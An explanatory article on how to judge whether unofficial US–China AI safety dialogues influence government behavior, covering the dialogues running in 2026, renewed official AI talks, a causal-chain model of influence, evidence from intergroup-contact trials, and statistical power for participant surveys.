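# How to judge whether unofficial AI safety dialogues change what states do

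## What the dialogues are and what counts as changing state behavior

Unofficial AI safety dialogues are private meetings where scientists, scholars and former officials from rival states, mostly the United States and China, discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Participants cannot bind their governments, but the organizations that run and fund the meetings believe that the discussions change what governments do, because participants go home and talk to officials. People who defend AI dialogues often cite the Pugwash Conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together during the Cold War to talk about nuclear weapons.

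### The tracks, and why they blur

Diplomats sort talks into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means talks among non-officials, such as scholars, scientists and retired diplomats or generals. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the non-officials in a private capacity. A dialogue's convener is the organization that runs it and chooses who attends.

Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explains why a government might want more than one kind of dialogue. At a Track 1.5 meeting, an official can go beyond the government's talking points and try out an idea without fear that it will be made public. Track 2 discussions, which include no officials, may be freer still because participants usually know their government's position but aren't expected to defend it.

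In practice, Track 1.5 and Track 2 are hard to tell apart. Founders Pledge, which advises donors on grants and has backed several US–China dialogues, gives a detailed account of how the meetings might work in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. It finds the label "Track 1.5" of little use. Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission, official observers sometimes sit in on meetings that conveners call pure Track 2, and both sides usually brief their governments afterward, by unspoken agreement. One participant in a dialogue on AI and biological risk told DefenseScoop that the other side surely had someone collecting information at every meeting, and that this was fine because a report through intelligence channels gets home faster.

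The blurred line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 makes effects harder to measure. Conveners choose the labels, so a comparison of the two partly reflects naming habits. Johnny Walsh of USIP notes that the kinds of academic exchange that have always taken place are now often called Track 2, so a rising count of dialogues need not mean more dialogue. A more serious problem is that governments can also influence the dialogues. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, once the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, recalls that the administration floated ideas in Track 2 meetings before raising them in formal channels. When that happens, a later policy resembles the dialogue because officials introduced the idea there.

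### The dialogues now running

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the subject as a fellow at the research organization GovAI. The table covers five dialogues that funders, conveners or journalists have described.

| Convener | Start | Participants | Public output |
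|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, with the non-profit FAR.AI as umbrella organization | 2023 | Senior AI scientists from China and Western countries | Joint statements on AI risk, among them one from Beijing |
| Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy | 2019 | Scholars and former officials | Work on shared meanings for terms such as "autonomy" |
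| INHR, a non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) | – | Former officials, including the retired US general Jack Shanahan | Participants' remarks to the press |
| Carnegie China | – | Americans and Chinese | – |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank | – | Specialists in economic policy, with AI as one topic | – |

Neither Founders Pledge nor NPR gives a start date for the last three. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which co-sponsored the Chinese table tennis team's 1972 tour of the United States, also runs several Track 2 discussions.

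Dialogues are fairly inexpensive to run. Founders Pledge estimates that a session costs between $100,000 and $300,000, mostly for hotel and conference rooms and for briefings before and after. Its own grants fit that range: $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue, $100,000 for Carnegie China and €115,000 for an INHR–CACDA session on AI and biology. If all 12 dialogues met once a year, they would cost between $1.2 million and $3.6 million in total. Founders Pledge warns donors against skimping. Nearly every organizer and participant its researcher interviewed stressed meeting in person, and many added that the real progress happens at the bar. Good hotels and business-class flights also help to attract senior people.

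### Where the official talks stand

Track 2 dialogues continued while official AI talks between the US and China lapsed. The two governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and agreed later that year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter. After Donald Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. As of July, the governments had still announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*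 (Chow, 2026).

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry disclosed that the two sides had already held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Their two texts are nearly identical (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it schedules the next exchange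 "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

The record since then is thinner. On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The committee convenes Track 2 dialogues, so it is part of the unofficial network whose influence is in question. A week later no public statement had specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that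 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

It is unclear from late-November press accounts whether the AI dialogue's promised November round took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a November 24 opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as due that month. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

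The unofficial dialogues continued for two years without leading to official talks. Official talks resumed at a summit of two presidents, weeks after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments with its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This sequence does not fit very well with the idea that unofficial dialogues bring about official ones. It is consistent with the more modest role that Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the CSIS dialogue, described to NPR. He said Track 2 meetings can buy time and prepare the ground for new engagements but cannot fill a vacuum of leadership.

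### Four levels of state behavior

Judging whether the dialogues changed what states do requires first defining what would count as a change. State behavior has four levels: what a government says, what it commits to, what it writes into its rules, and what it does in practice.

A state's speech, commitments and rules can easily move in different directions. Shortly before the May summit, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI safety risks as a challenge that China and the United States share, which counts as speech. The September announcement of an incident channel counts as a commitment. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

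Former negotiators worry most about the gap between commitment and practice. Kimmel gives two examples. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking, an agreement Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed American airspace, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises, and the Chinese side did not connect the call. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way. It would count as practice only if one side sent a warning and the other side answered.

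When officials begin to use a phrase from a dialogue, their speech has changed, but an evaluator learns little from this about the other levels of state behavior. Conveners who say their meetings "influence policy" seldom specify which level they mean.

### Five links between a meeting and a change in practice

Transfer is the movement of ideas, information or people from an unofficial dialogue into official decisions. Rosarie Tucci of USIP lists the usual means: confidential briefings and memos for officials, and speeches, op-eds and interviews for the public.

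A dialogue meeting changes practice only if five things happen: a participant learns something, the participant reports it home, an official takes note, a decision reflects it, and practice follows the decision. Suppose an American scientist learns from Chinese colleagues how they test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. She writes a memo to a former colleague at the Commerce Department, who brings it up at a meeting. The department's next guidance on testing includes the method, and laboratories then use it.

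The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances of its links:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a link holds given that the earlier ones did. Put every link at 60%, which is a made-up figure and perhaps a generous one, and $P = 0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, or about 8%. Now suppose that an evaluator proves beyond doubt that the participant learned something. That sets $p_1$ to 1 and leaves $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$. Certainty about what happened in the room moves the estimate from 8% to 13%.

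Evidence about a weak link matters much more than evidence about a strong one. If four links each have a 90% chance of holding and the fifth has a 10% chance, the chance that all five hold is just under 7%. Proving one of the strong links raises that to a little over 7%, while proving the weak one raises it to 66%. Evidence about learning is the easiest to collect, since a convener can ask the participants, but learning is probably not the link that fails in most cases.

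Numbers in the room help, up to a point. Suppose that ten participants each have a 22% chance ($0.6^3$) of learning something, reporting it and getting an official to take note. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 91%. But they all depend on the same decision and on the same practice afterward, and those two links together still hold only 36% of the time. The total comes to about 33%, and no number of extra participants can push it above 36%. (Real participants are not independent either, as they tend to know the same officials.)

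Proposals from unofficial dialogues may fail when they reach officials. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official US–China talks, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate the value and feasibility of twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials rated only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software above 50% for feasibility, while the Track 2 group was more hopeful about almost every topic. This is weak evidence, since the thirteen people came from one researcher's contacts and referrals, but it is consistent with officials finding proposals unrealistic that sound promising in a dialogue.

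Dialogues can be worth funding even when they have a low probability of changing what states do. At 8%, a $200,000 session that starts one such chain costs about $2.6 million per expected change in practice, which could be very cheap if the change is important. But at those odds, proof that a meeting went well is not proof that it influenced a state.

Even a complete chain would not settle how much credit a dialogue deserves. Attribution is the claim that a dialogue produced an outcome, while contribution is the weaker claim that it was one of several causes. In the case of the incident channel, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that works with Brookings, recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents on May 12, 2026, four months before the governments announced one. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University recommended incident reporting and early warning the same week,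 crisis hotlines have been a familiar idea since the Cold War, and it was Bessent who put the proposal to Chinese officials. Attribution would require showing that there would have been no channel without the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, and no public evidence comes close to showing that. The meetings may have contributed, but the only evidence so far is the timing, which is weak evidence because the idea was already widespread.

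### Seven routes to influence

Founders Pledge lists seven overlapping ways a dialogue might work. Most of them explain how the middle links could hold.

1. *Transparency, trust and information exchange.* Rivals who cannot see each other's capabilities or intentions tend to assume the worst and arm accordingly. A meeting gives each side something to check its assumptions against, even when the other side is guarded: who attends, who defers to whom and which scientists get a respectful hearing are all clues.
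2. *Problem solving.* Experts work out technical or legal details that busy diplomats lack the time or knowledge for. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", by analogy with the theory that lobbyists mostly do free work for legislators who already agree with them.
3. *Expert communities.* People who know both AI and the other country are scarce, and governments may later hire those who have attended.
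4. *Support for official talks.* Officials can have a participant float a proposal and see how the other side reacts, at no risk of a public rebuff.
5. *Hedging against political change.* A dialogue can continue when a new administration drops official talks, and can take in the officials who have just lost their jobs.
6. *Raising an issue's salience.* Eminent participants bring a neglected danger to the attention of several governments at once, through private briefings or joint statements.
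7. *Backchannels in a crisis.* Participants have each other's phone numbers and some idea of whom to believe.

Founders Pledge thinks salience is the strongest of these, partly because a foreign donor has few other ways to reach policymakers in a country like China. Its most complete example comes from a former US policymaker who worked at the Defense Department in 2020. According to this person, Chinese officials feared that year that an American attack was imminent and passed the worry to US institutions through Track 2 and Track 1.5 contacts. It reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. If this account is right, a concern raised through these contacts led to official action. However, the account rests on one unnamed interviewee, and although other accounts confirm the call, it could have had other causes.

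The list comes from Founders Pledge, which is fairly open about its interest in the subject. It funds such dialogues and drew on interviews with organizers and participants as well as policymakers. It presents the routes as ways that dialogues can work, without claiming to prove that they do, and concedes that self-promotion makes some of the historical success stories hard to evaluate. The list is most useful as a set of hypotheses, because each route should leave different evidence. For example, if dialogues work by supplying experts to governments, their alumni should hold official posts, and if they work by solving technical problems, the solutions should appear in official drafts.

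### Why the evidence is hard to get

Confidentiality is part of the format. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. An evaluator who publicly attributed remarks to participants would damage the dialogue they were studying. The later links between dialogue and state behavior are even harder to observe, because briefings to officials are private and intelligence reports are secret. Most of the remaining evidence is testimony from participants and conveners, who have a motive to believe their time was well spent.

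Twelve dialogues, two main governments and a handful of official agreements since 2024 are also too few cases for much statistical analysis. The twelve dialogues are not a fair sample of possible dialogues either. Founders Pledge advises against funding any that have no connection to policymaking, and it prefers conveners who already know the right officials. That is sensible for a donor, but it means that the dialogues most likely to show an effect are the ones whose members could have reached the same officials anyway. An evaluator therefore faces selection bias, meaning that the cases studied differ from the rest in ways that also affect the result.

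The remaining obstacle is that months or years can separate a conversation from a decision. In that time new models appear, presidents meet and officials change jobs, and any of these can produce the same policy by itself. In the US–China record of 2026, all of them happened within about seven months. The fact that a dialogue discussed an idea before a government adopted it is therefore weak evidence of influence unless somebody can also show the steps in between.

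## Surveys of participants and randomized trials

The easiest way to find out whether a dialogue had any effect is for the convener to survey participants before and after the meeting and compare their answers. Researchers who study prejudice have gone further and run randomized trials, in which chance decides who meets members of a group they distrust. No such trial of an AI dialogue appears to exist, but the prejudice trials give a rough idea of how much meeting people changes minds. Learning is only the first of the five links between a meeting and a change in practice. A few experiments with officials bear on the later links.

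### What a before-and-after survey measures

Suppose twenty people attend a dialogue on AI. A week before and a week after, the convener asks how much they trust the other side's scientists, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rises from 3.8 to 4.5. To attribute this rise in reported trust to the dialogue, the convener has to assume that the average would otherwise have stayed at 3.8.

The meeting might not have caused the change in participants' answers. Anyone who filled in the forms in March and June 2026 would have seen news of the alarm over Mythos and the Beijing summit in between. People who sign up when they are unusually worried also tend to return to their normal level of worry, whatever happens at the meeting. And after three days as guests, most people can guess which answers would please the convener, and may give them out of politeness.

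A control group of similar people who did not attend lets evaluators account for changes in opinion caused by news or gradual drift, because these affect both groups. It does not correct for polite answers, since only the participants have a reason to please the host.

*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for USIP, reports that most dialogues between hostile groups seem to have improved how participants think and feel about the other side. However, few of the studies it reviewed measured changes in behavior, and few used randomized controls. Surveys that detect a change may not explain it. For example, trust rose after one Georgian–Abkhaz dialogue, but researchers know very little about why.

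### What trials of contact have found

*Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage 2005) followed people who had attended a four-day peace workshop, fairly similar to a Track 2 meeting, during Sri Lanka's ethnic conflict. A year later, they showed more empathy toward the other ethnic group than two control groups did. They also gave more money to help poor children of that group, which is better evidence than the empathy scores because giving costs something. But attendance was not random, so part of the gap may have existed beforehand. A later Sri Lankan study used random assignment. In a report for USIP, Kate Lonergan describes a reconciliation program at the University of Colombo that may have had only a limited impact on attitudes. She points to its short timeline and the risk of selection bias.

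The results of single studies like these conflict, so researchers pool them. Most of the studies are based on the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. It holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice when the two sides have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the backing of authorities. Most Track 2 dialogues come close to meeting all four conditions.

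The pooled results at first looked very good. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact were typically less prejudiced. The mean correlation that Pettigrew and Tropp report is about –0.215, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and –1 a perfect inverse one, and 94% of the samples pointed the same way. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 67th percentile for tolerance. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers differ from one another.)

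Most of these studies, though, compared people who happened to have contact with people who did not, and less prejudiced people seek out more contact. Only 5% were experiments. *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) included only the 27 trials it found that assigned contact at random and measured results at least a day after the contact began. The average effect was still 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.55, but the larger trials found smaller effects. That pattern usually means that small trials with disappointing results were not published.

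Two newer reviews deal with this problem by looking at trials whose plans were publicly registered in advance, which makes it harder to hide a null result or switch to a more flattering outcome. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard 2026) puts the average effect at 0.29 standard deviations across 61 papers and at 0.15 in the registered ones. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2025) pooled 41 registered trials with 39,623 participants and counted only the primary outcomes named in advance. The average effect was 0.08, or 0.13 where the program combined contact with something else, such as job training. An effect of 0.08 would raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%.

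The estimated effect of contact on prejudice has shrunk about fivefold as methods improved. Contact probably reduces prejudice a little, and a tenth of a standard deviation is a reasonable working figure for a typical program.

Conveners can learn little about design from either review. Lowe found that in-person programs that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. The most consistent predictor of success was meeting online, which conflicts with some organizers' insistence that dialogues must happen face to face. However, only seven of the 41 trials were online, and they may have differed in other ways. Clochard tested a long list of program features and could explain less than 30% of the variation in results.

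The choice of control group also matters. In one Nigerian trial that Paluck and colleagues describe, researchers put Christian and Muslim men into computer classes, some mixed and some single-religion. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had made their members discriminate more than men who took no class. Contact with the other side had not reduced prejudice. An evaluator who compared a US–China meeting with two separate national meetings could similarly credit the joint meeting with improving attitudes when the national meetings had made them worse.

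### A trial in which contact backfired

Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025), in *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, compared intergroup contact with lessons in empathy. They worked with Amel, a Lebanese charity that runs a 12-week support program for vulnerable young people, and collected data on 887 Lebanese and Syrian youths in 81 classes. Some classes mixed the two nationalities and others did not. Some classes of each type had lessons on skills such as active listening and resolving disputes, and the rest had placebo lessons on health and nutrition.

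About two weeks after the program ended, the young people answered a survey. Amel then invited them to two dance performances, one celebrating Syrian culture and one Lebanese, and the researchers recorded who came. They used attendance partly because participants in such programs can learn the "right" answer to a survey question without changing their views, and attendance is harder to fake.

The mixed classes had almost no effect on prejudice. Young people who had been in them reported more skill at handling conflicts, but they were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to attend the event for the other group's culture. The drop came entirely from the Lebanese, the dominant group. The empathy lessons raised an index of closeness to the other group by roughly 20 percentage points and made Lebanese youths more likely to say that refugees should be allowed to stay. The backlash among the Lebanese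 was worse when mixed classes included empathy lessons.

Judged by the survey alone, contact would have looked mildly useful. Participants in an AI dialogue could easily show the same split, saying they understand the other side better and then declining the next invitation.

### Whether the change lasts

Participants in an AI dialogue may have to wait months for a chance to use what they learned. Fisher and colleagues conclude that studies have found contradictory results on whether attitude changes last. Some evidence suggests that the gains reverse after participants go home, especially if the conflict continues.

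The individual trials in Lowe's review are just as mixed, and they show that a longer program does not reliably produce a longer-lasting effect. In Norway, men whom the army randomly assigned to share rooms with women during an eight-week boot camp held more egalitarian views afterward, but the difference had disappeared six months later. In India, Hindu and Muslim boys who attended a two-week youth camp had more friends from the other religion, and that effect fully persisted a year later. In Afghanistan, more than 300 hours of job training alongside migrants had no effect on locals' attitudes at any point.

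Goodwill can fade, and how much this matters depends on how a dialogue is supposed to influence states. A backchannel between two people who met once in 2024 may be of little use in a crisis in 2027. But if a participant learns how a Chinese laboratory tests its models and sends an official a memo about it that week, the information stays on record, and it hardly matters how she feels about the laboratory's staff the following spring.

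### From students and villagers to invited experts

The people in the trials are not much like the people at an AI dialogue. Of the 27 trials Paluck and colleagues found, 13 studied college students and only six studied adults over 25. Four of those six had smaller effects than the average, and none of the 27 tested contact between races among people over 25. The newer trials cover older people and more countries, but their subjects are mostly groups such as military recruits and job trainees.

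There is reason to expect a smaller effect among experts, because they attend by choice and people who choose contact have less prejudice to reduce. This selection can be strong. In the Lebanese trial, Amel's staff told Mousa and colleagues that Lebanese and Syrian families tended to avoid each other when they signed up for programs, so random assignment put people into mixed classes they would never have chosen. Dialogue conveners instead recruit people who already seek contact, often those who have been traveling to Beijing for twenty years.

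The effect could also be larger, because dialogues are much more intensive than most trials. The median trial in Lowe's review involved one hour of contact, and in half of the trials each participant met only one member of the other group. A dialogue lasts days and may reconvene every year. But the Norwegian boot camps had disappointing results even though recruits spent over a thousand hours together.

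The bigger mismatch is that nearly all the trials measure whether people came to like or accept another group, while an AI dialogue is supposed to change beliefs about particular facts. Examples are whether Chinese companies test their models for the ability to help with bioweapons, and whether American officials would answer a call about a runaway system. Someone can quickly and completely change her mind about such a fact without liking anyone more. The contact trials provide little evidence about these beliefs, and the effects on them could be far larger than 0.08.

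Some changes in participants' views that a prejudice researcher would count as failures could be useful to a government. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton graduate workshop's report on Track 2 in the Middle East, notes that participants sometimes come away less confident that the two sides can agree. If the two sides really are far apart, those participants' views have become more accurate.

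Contact changes how people treat those they have met much more than how they see the whole group, and this finding does seem to carry over. Lowe describes a trial that randomly assigned Iraqi Christians to football teams, some of which included Muslim players. Six months after it ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but no more likely to go to a mixed social event or visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city. This is encouraging for a crisis backchannel, which only needs two particular people to trust each other. It is harder for a dialogue to make Americans more confident in the Chinese government's promises, and it would be a little worrying if meeting one likeable scientist were enough to do so.

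### How small an effect twenty people can reveal

A survey of one dialogue also has a problem of size. Statisticians call the chance that a study detects a real effect its power. The usual standard is 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Those two conditions correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96, and for $n$ people who answer the same questions twice, the smallest effect the survey can reliably detect is about

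$$d = \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 20 participants this gives 0.63, and an adjustment for the small sample raises it to about 0.66 standard deviations. If the evaluator compares $n$ participants with $n$ controls who didn't attend, each group adds its own noise, and the formula becomes

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For 20 participants and 20 controls that comes to 0.89, or about 0.9 after the same adjustment.

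The first design looks more sensitive, but it picks up the effects of news and politeness as readily as those of the dialogue. Its 0.66 is also in a different unit, standard deviations of the change in people's answers, which are small when people hold steady views. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the survey can detect a shift of about 0.42 standard deviations of the answers themselves. An evaluator can get some of the same benefit by surveying the controls twice.

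Both thresholds are far above the usual effect of contact. The table gives the number of people an evaluator would need in each group, participants and controls, to detect the average effect in each review.

| Review | Average effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 0.43 | 85 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 0.39 | 105 |
| Clochard, all papers | 0.29 | 190 |
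| Clochard, registered trials | 0.15 | 700 |
| Lowe | 0.08 | 2,450 |

If the true effect is 0.08 standard deviations, a survey of 20 participants and 20 controls has about a 6% chance of finding a statistically significant result, compared with 5% if there were no effect at all. In a study that small, only an observed difference of at least 0.64 standard deviations would be significant, so any significant positive result would overstate the true effect at least eightfold. A convener who runs such a survey every year and publishes only the good years will end up with a record that looks impressive but is not evidence that the dialogues work.

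Pooling participants from several dialogues helps only to a limited extent. All 12 AI dialogues that Concordia counts, with 20 people each, would supply 240 participants. Surveying them twice could detect an effect as small as about 0.18 standard deviations. But people at the same meeting hear the same speakers and sit through the same sessions, so their answers are correlated. If just 5% of the variation lies between meetings, the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.25. Some experts also attend several dialogues, so the pool would contain fewer than 240 different people.

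It is also unclear where the controls would come from. A convener could list 40 acceptable guests and pick 20 at random, but most conveners would refuse, since choosing the guests is a large part of their job. They would more readily accept a lottery for the last few seats, but that would make the sample even smaller.

A small survey can still be useful if it asks about things on which a large shift is plausible. Suppose participants estimate the probability that a claim is true before and after a meeting, and the changes in their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An average shift of 0.66 standard deviations is then about 13 points, which a meeting could easily produce on a question most guests had never thought about.

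### Whether officials act on what they hear

Most contact trials measure effects only on participants. Mousa and colleagues also surveyed 595 parents of the young people in their program and found that the parents' views had not changed. This suggests that what participants learn doesn't spread by itself, even within a household. It is weak evidence about dialogues, though, because an expert who briefs former colleagues has more standing with them than a twelve-year-old has with their parents.

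*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on the later links, which covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers told a random selection of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Informing the mayors raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. In a separate experiment, local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them.

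The researchers checked what the municipalities did, so those 10 points cover the last three links together, from an official taking note to a change in practice. Using 10% for those three links in the earlier made-up example lowers the chance that the whole chain holds from about 8% to under 4%. A $200,000 session then costs about $5.6 million per expected change in practice.

For AI policy, even 10% may be too high. Tax letters are cheap and uncontroversial, a mayor can order them without asking anyone, and the researchers had no reason to mislead him. An official who hears about Chinese testing methods from a dialogue participant has to wonder whether the Chinese scientist told the truth, and then has to persuade several other agencies. But participants often brief former colleagues, who may have asked for the information. An official who needs to know something they can learn only through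 the dialogue is probably much more likely to act than a mayor who came to a presentation.

Officials also don't weigh everything they hear evenly. In experiments with people who work on development policy, Vivalt and Coville (2023, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*) found that policymakers changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. If this holds for security officials, a participant's hopeful impression from one dinner may influence them more than it should, and a colleague's well-founded warning less. Security officials may well have the opposite bias, since their job is to expect the worst, but nobody seems to have tested this.

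A convener could run a version of the Brazilian experiment by sending a memo about a dialogue to a random half of a list of officials and then seeing which offices asked for more or used the material. Sample size is again a problem. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of offices that respond, the convener would need about 290 offices in each group, or 580 in all, which is more than the 535 voting members of Congress. An outside evaluator could not run the experiment in China.

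### What a good survey would ask

Allen and colleagues interviewed 80 organizers and participants, then drew up a short survey for guests to complete before, during and after a dialogue. They argued that practitioners do their own field a disservice when they say their work can't be measured, and recommended that funders require independent evaluators and set aside a fixed part of each budget to pay for them. The survey's timing and the use of independent evaluators are both worth copying. The survey's questions suit an AI dialogue less well. They cover participants' perceptions of the conflict, and effects on such general attitudes tend to be small and hardest to detect among twenty people.

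A survey for an AI dialogue would do better with specific beliefs, stated as probabilities, and with a record of what participants did next. For example:

- What is the probability that a leading Chinese AI company will delay a model for safety reasons before the end of 2027?
- What share of the other side's participants would support an incident channel that also covered military systems?
- Three months later: whom have you briefed about the meeting, when, and in what form?
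- Has any official come back to you with a question about it?

The answer to the first question will eventually be known, so the evaluator can score each participant's forecast. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who moves from 30% to 70% on something that then happens cuts her error from 0.49 to 0.09. If it had not happened, the same shift would mean the meeting had misled her, which an ordinary satisfaction survey would not show.

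Researchers can score the second question the same day, because participants from the other side are there to say what they think. Suppose that before the meeting the Americans guess, on average, that 30% of the Chinese participants would support the wider channel, and 70% say they would. If the Americans' average guess after the meeting is 60%, their error has dropped from 40 points to 10. A guess meant to please the host earns no credit unless it is accurate. The method depends on honest answers from the other side, and Chinese participants may feel obliged to give the official position. The Americans would then have learned only to predict that position, which still has some value to a negotiator.

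The third and fourth questions go beyond what participants learned and cover whether they reported home and whether an official took note. Participants are most likely to exaggerate on these questions, because people like to think that they have influence. Asking for a date and a format helps, because somebody could check "a two-page memo to an office at the Commerce Department on 14 October" more easily than "I briefed the administration". If a name would expose an official, the participant can give only the agency and the rank. An evaluator with access to a few of the recipients can ask them separately whether they remember the briefing and what it contained.

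Two further precautions against flattering answers take little effort. The evaluator should collect the forms and withhold them from the convener, who decides whom to invite next time. Sealing the forms until a later date would encourage still more candor. The survey should also include a few questions on subjects that were not on the agenda, which serve the same purpose as the health and nutrition lessons in the Lebanese trial. If participants' beliefs about open-source models move by 15 points after a meeting that never mentioned them, then news or politeness is moving the answers, and a 15-point shift on the topics the meeting did discuss is no evidence that it worked.

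## Comparisons across many dialogues

Surveys mostly cover only the participants. To find out whether dialogues change what governments do, an evaluator can compare dialogues and see which ones were followed by agreements or new policies. Some researchers do this statistically, across large numbers of conflicts. Others take three or four dialogues and ask the same detailed questions about each.

### What the statistics on mediation show

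Nobody seems to have compiled statistics on the results of AI dialogues. The closest evidence is about mediation, in which a third party helps two sides settle a conflict. Böhmelt (2010), *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, was the first large statistical study of whether official or unofficial mediators get better results. It counted states and international organizations as official (Track 1), and private individuals and non-governmental organizations as unofficial. It also counted Track 1.5 as unofficial, according to the definitions that Carson (2012) quotes from it in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*. The study measured success by the outcome of the mediation, so it does not cover whether anyone's practice changed later.

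Among mediators working alone, official ones tended to do best, which Böhmelt attributes to their greater leverage and resources. But official and unofficial mediators could do better together.

Mediators do not pick their conflicts at random. Böhmelt therefore used a selection model, which estimates how likely each conflict was to attract a mediator and adjusts the estimates of success to match. This helps account for differences between conflicts that had mediators and conflicts that had none. Judging Track 2, however, requires comparing mediated conflicts that also had unofficial help with those that did not, and the model does not necessarily explain why only some attracted that help.

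### How selection can create or hide an effect

Suppose there are 200 disputes. In 100 of them, the two sides are close to agreement and have a 40% chance of reaching it. The other 100 are stuck and have a 10% chance. Suppose also that dialogues have no effect, and that conveners slightly prefer promising disputes, so they hold dialogues in 58 of the promising ones and 42 of the stuck ones.

The 100 disputes with a dialogue would produce about 27 agreements (40% of 58 plus 10% of 42), and the 100 without one would produce about 23. A mild preference for promising disputes would therefore be enough to make useless dialogues appear to raise the chance of agreement by about a fifth. Such a preference could explain part of the advantage that Böhmelt found for combined efforts.

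Selection can also hide a real effect. If conveners instead favor stuck disputes, choosing 58 of them and 42 promising ones, and a dialogue multiplies the chance of agreement by 1.2, the groups with and without dialogues both end up with about 27 agreements. The dialogues then appear to have no effect.

Conveners seem to start dialogues both when governments are negotiating and when talks have failed. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) inventoried 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives between 1992 and 2004. Of those aimed at ideas for a political agreement, 28 took place between the Oslo accord of 1993 and the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and nine came afterward. The later period was shorter, but the rate still fell from roughly four a year to two. Because these dialogues were more common while governments were negotiating, a researcher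 would find dialogues and negotiations together whether or not one helped the other. But the Geneva Initiative, led by the former Israeli deputy foreign minister Yossi Beilin, tried to revive negotiations after they had collapsed.

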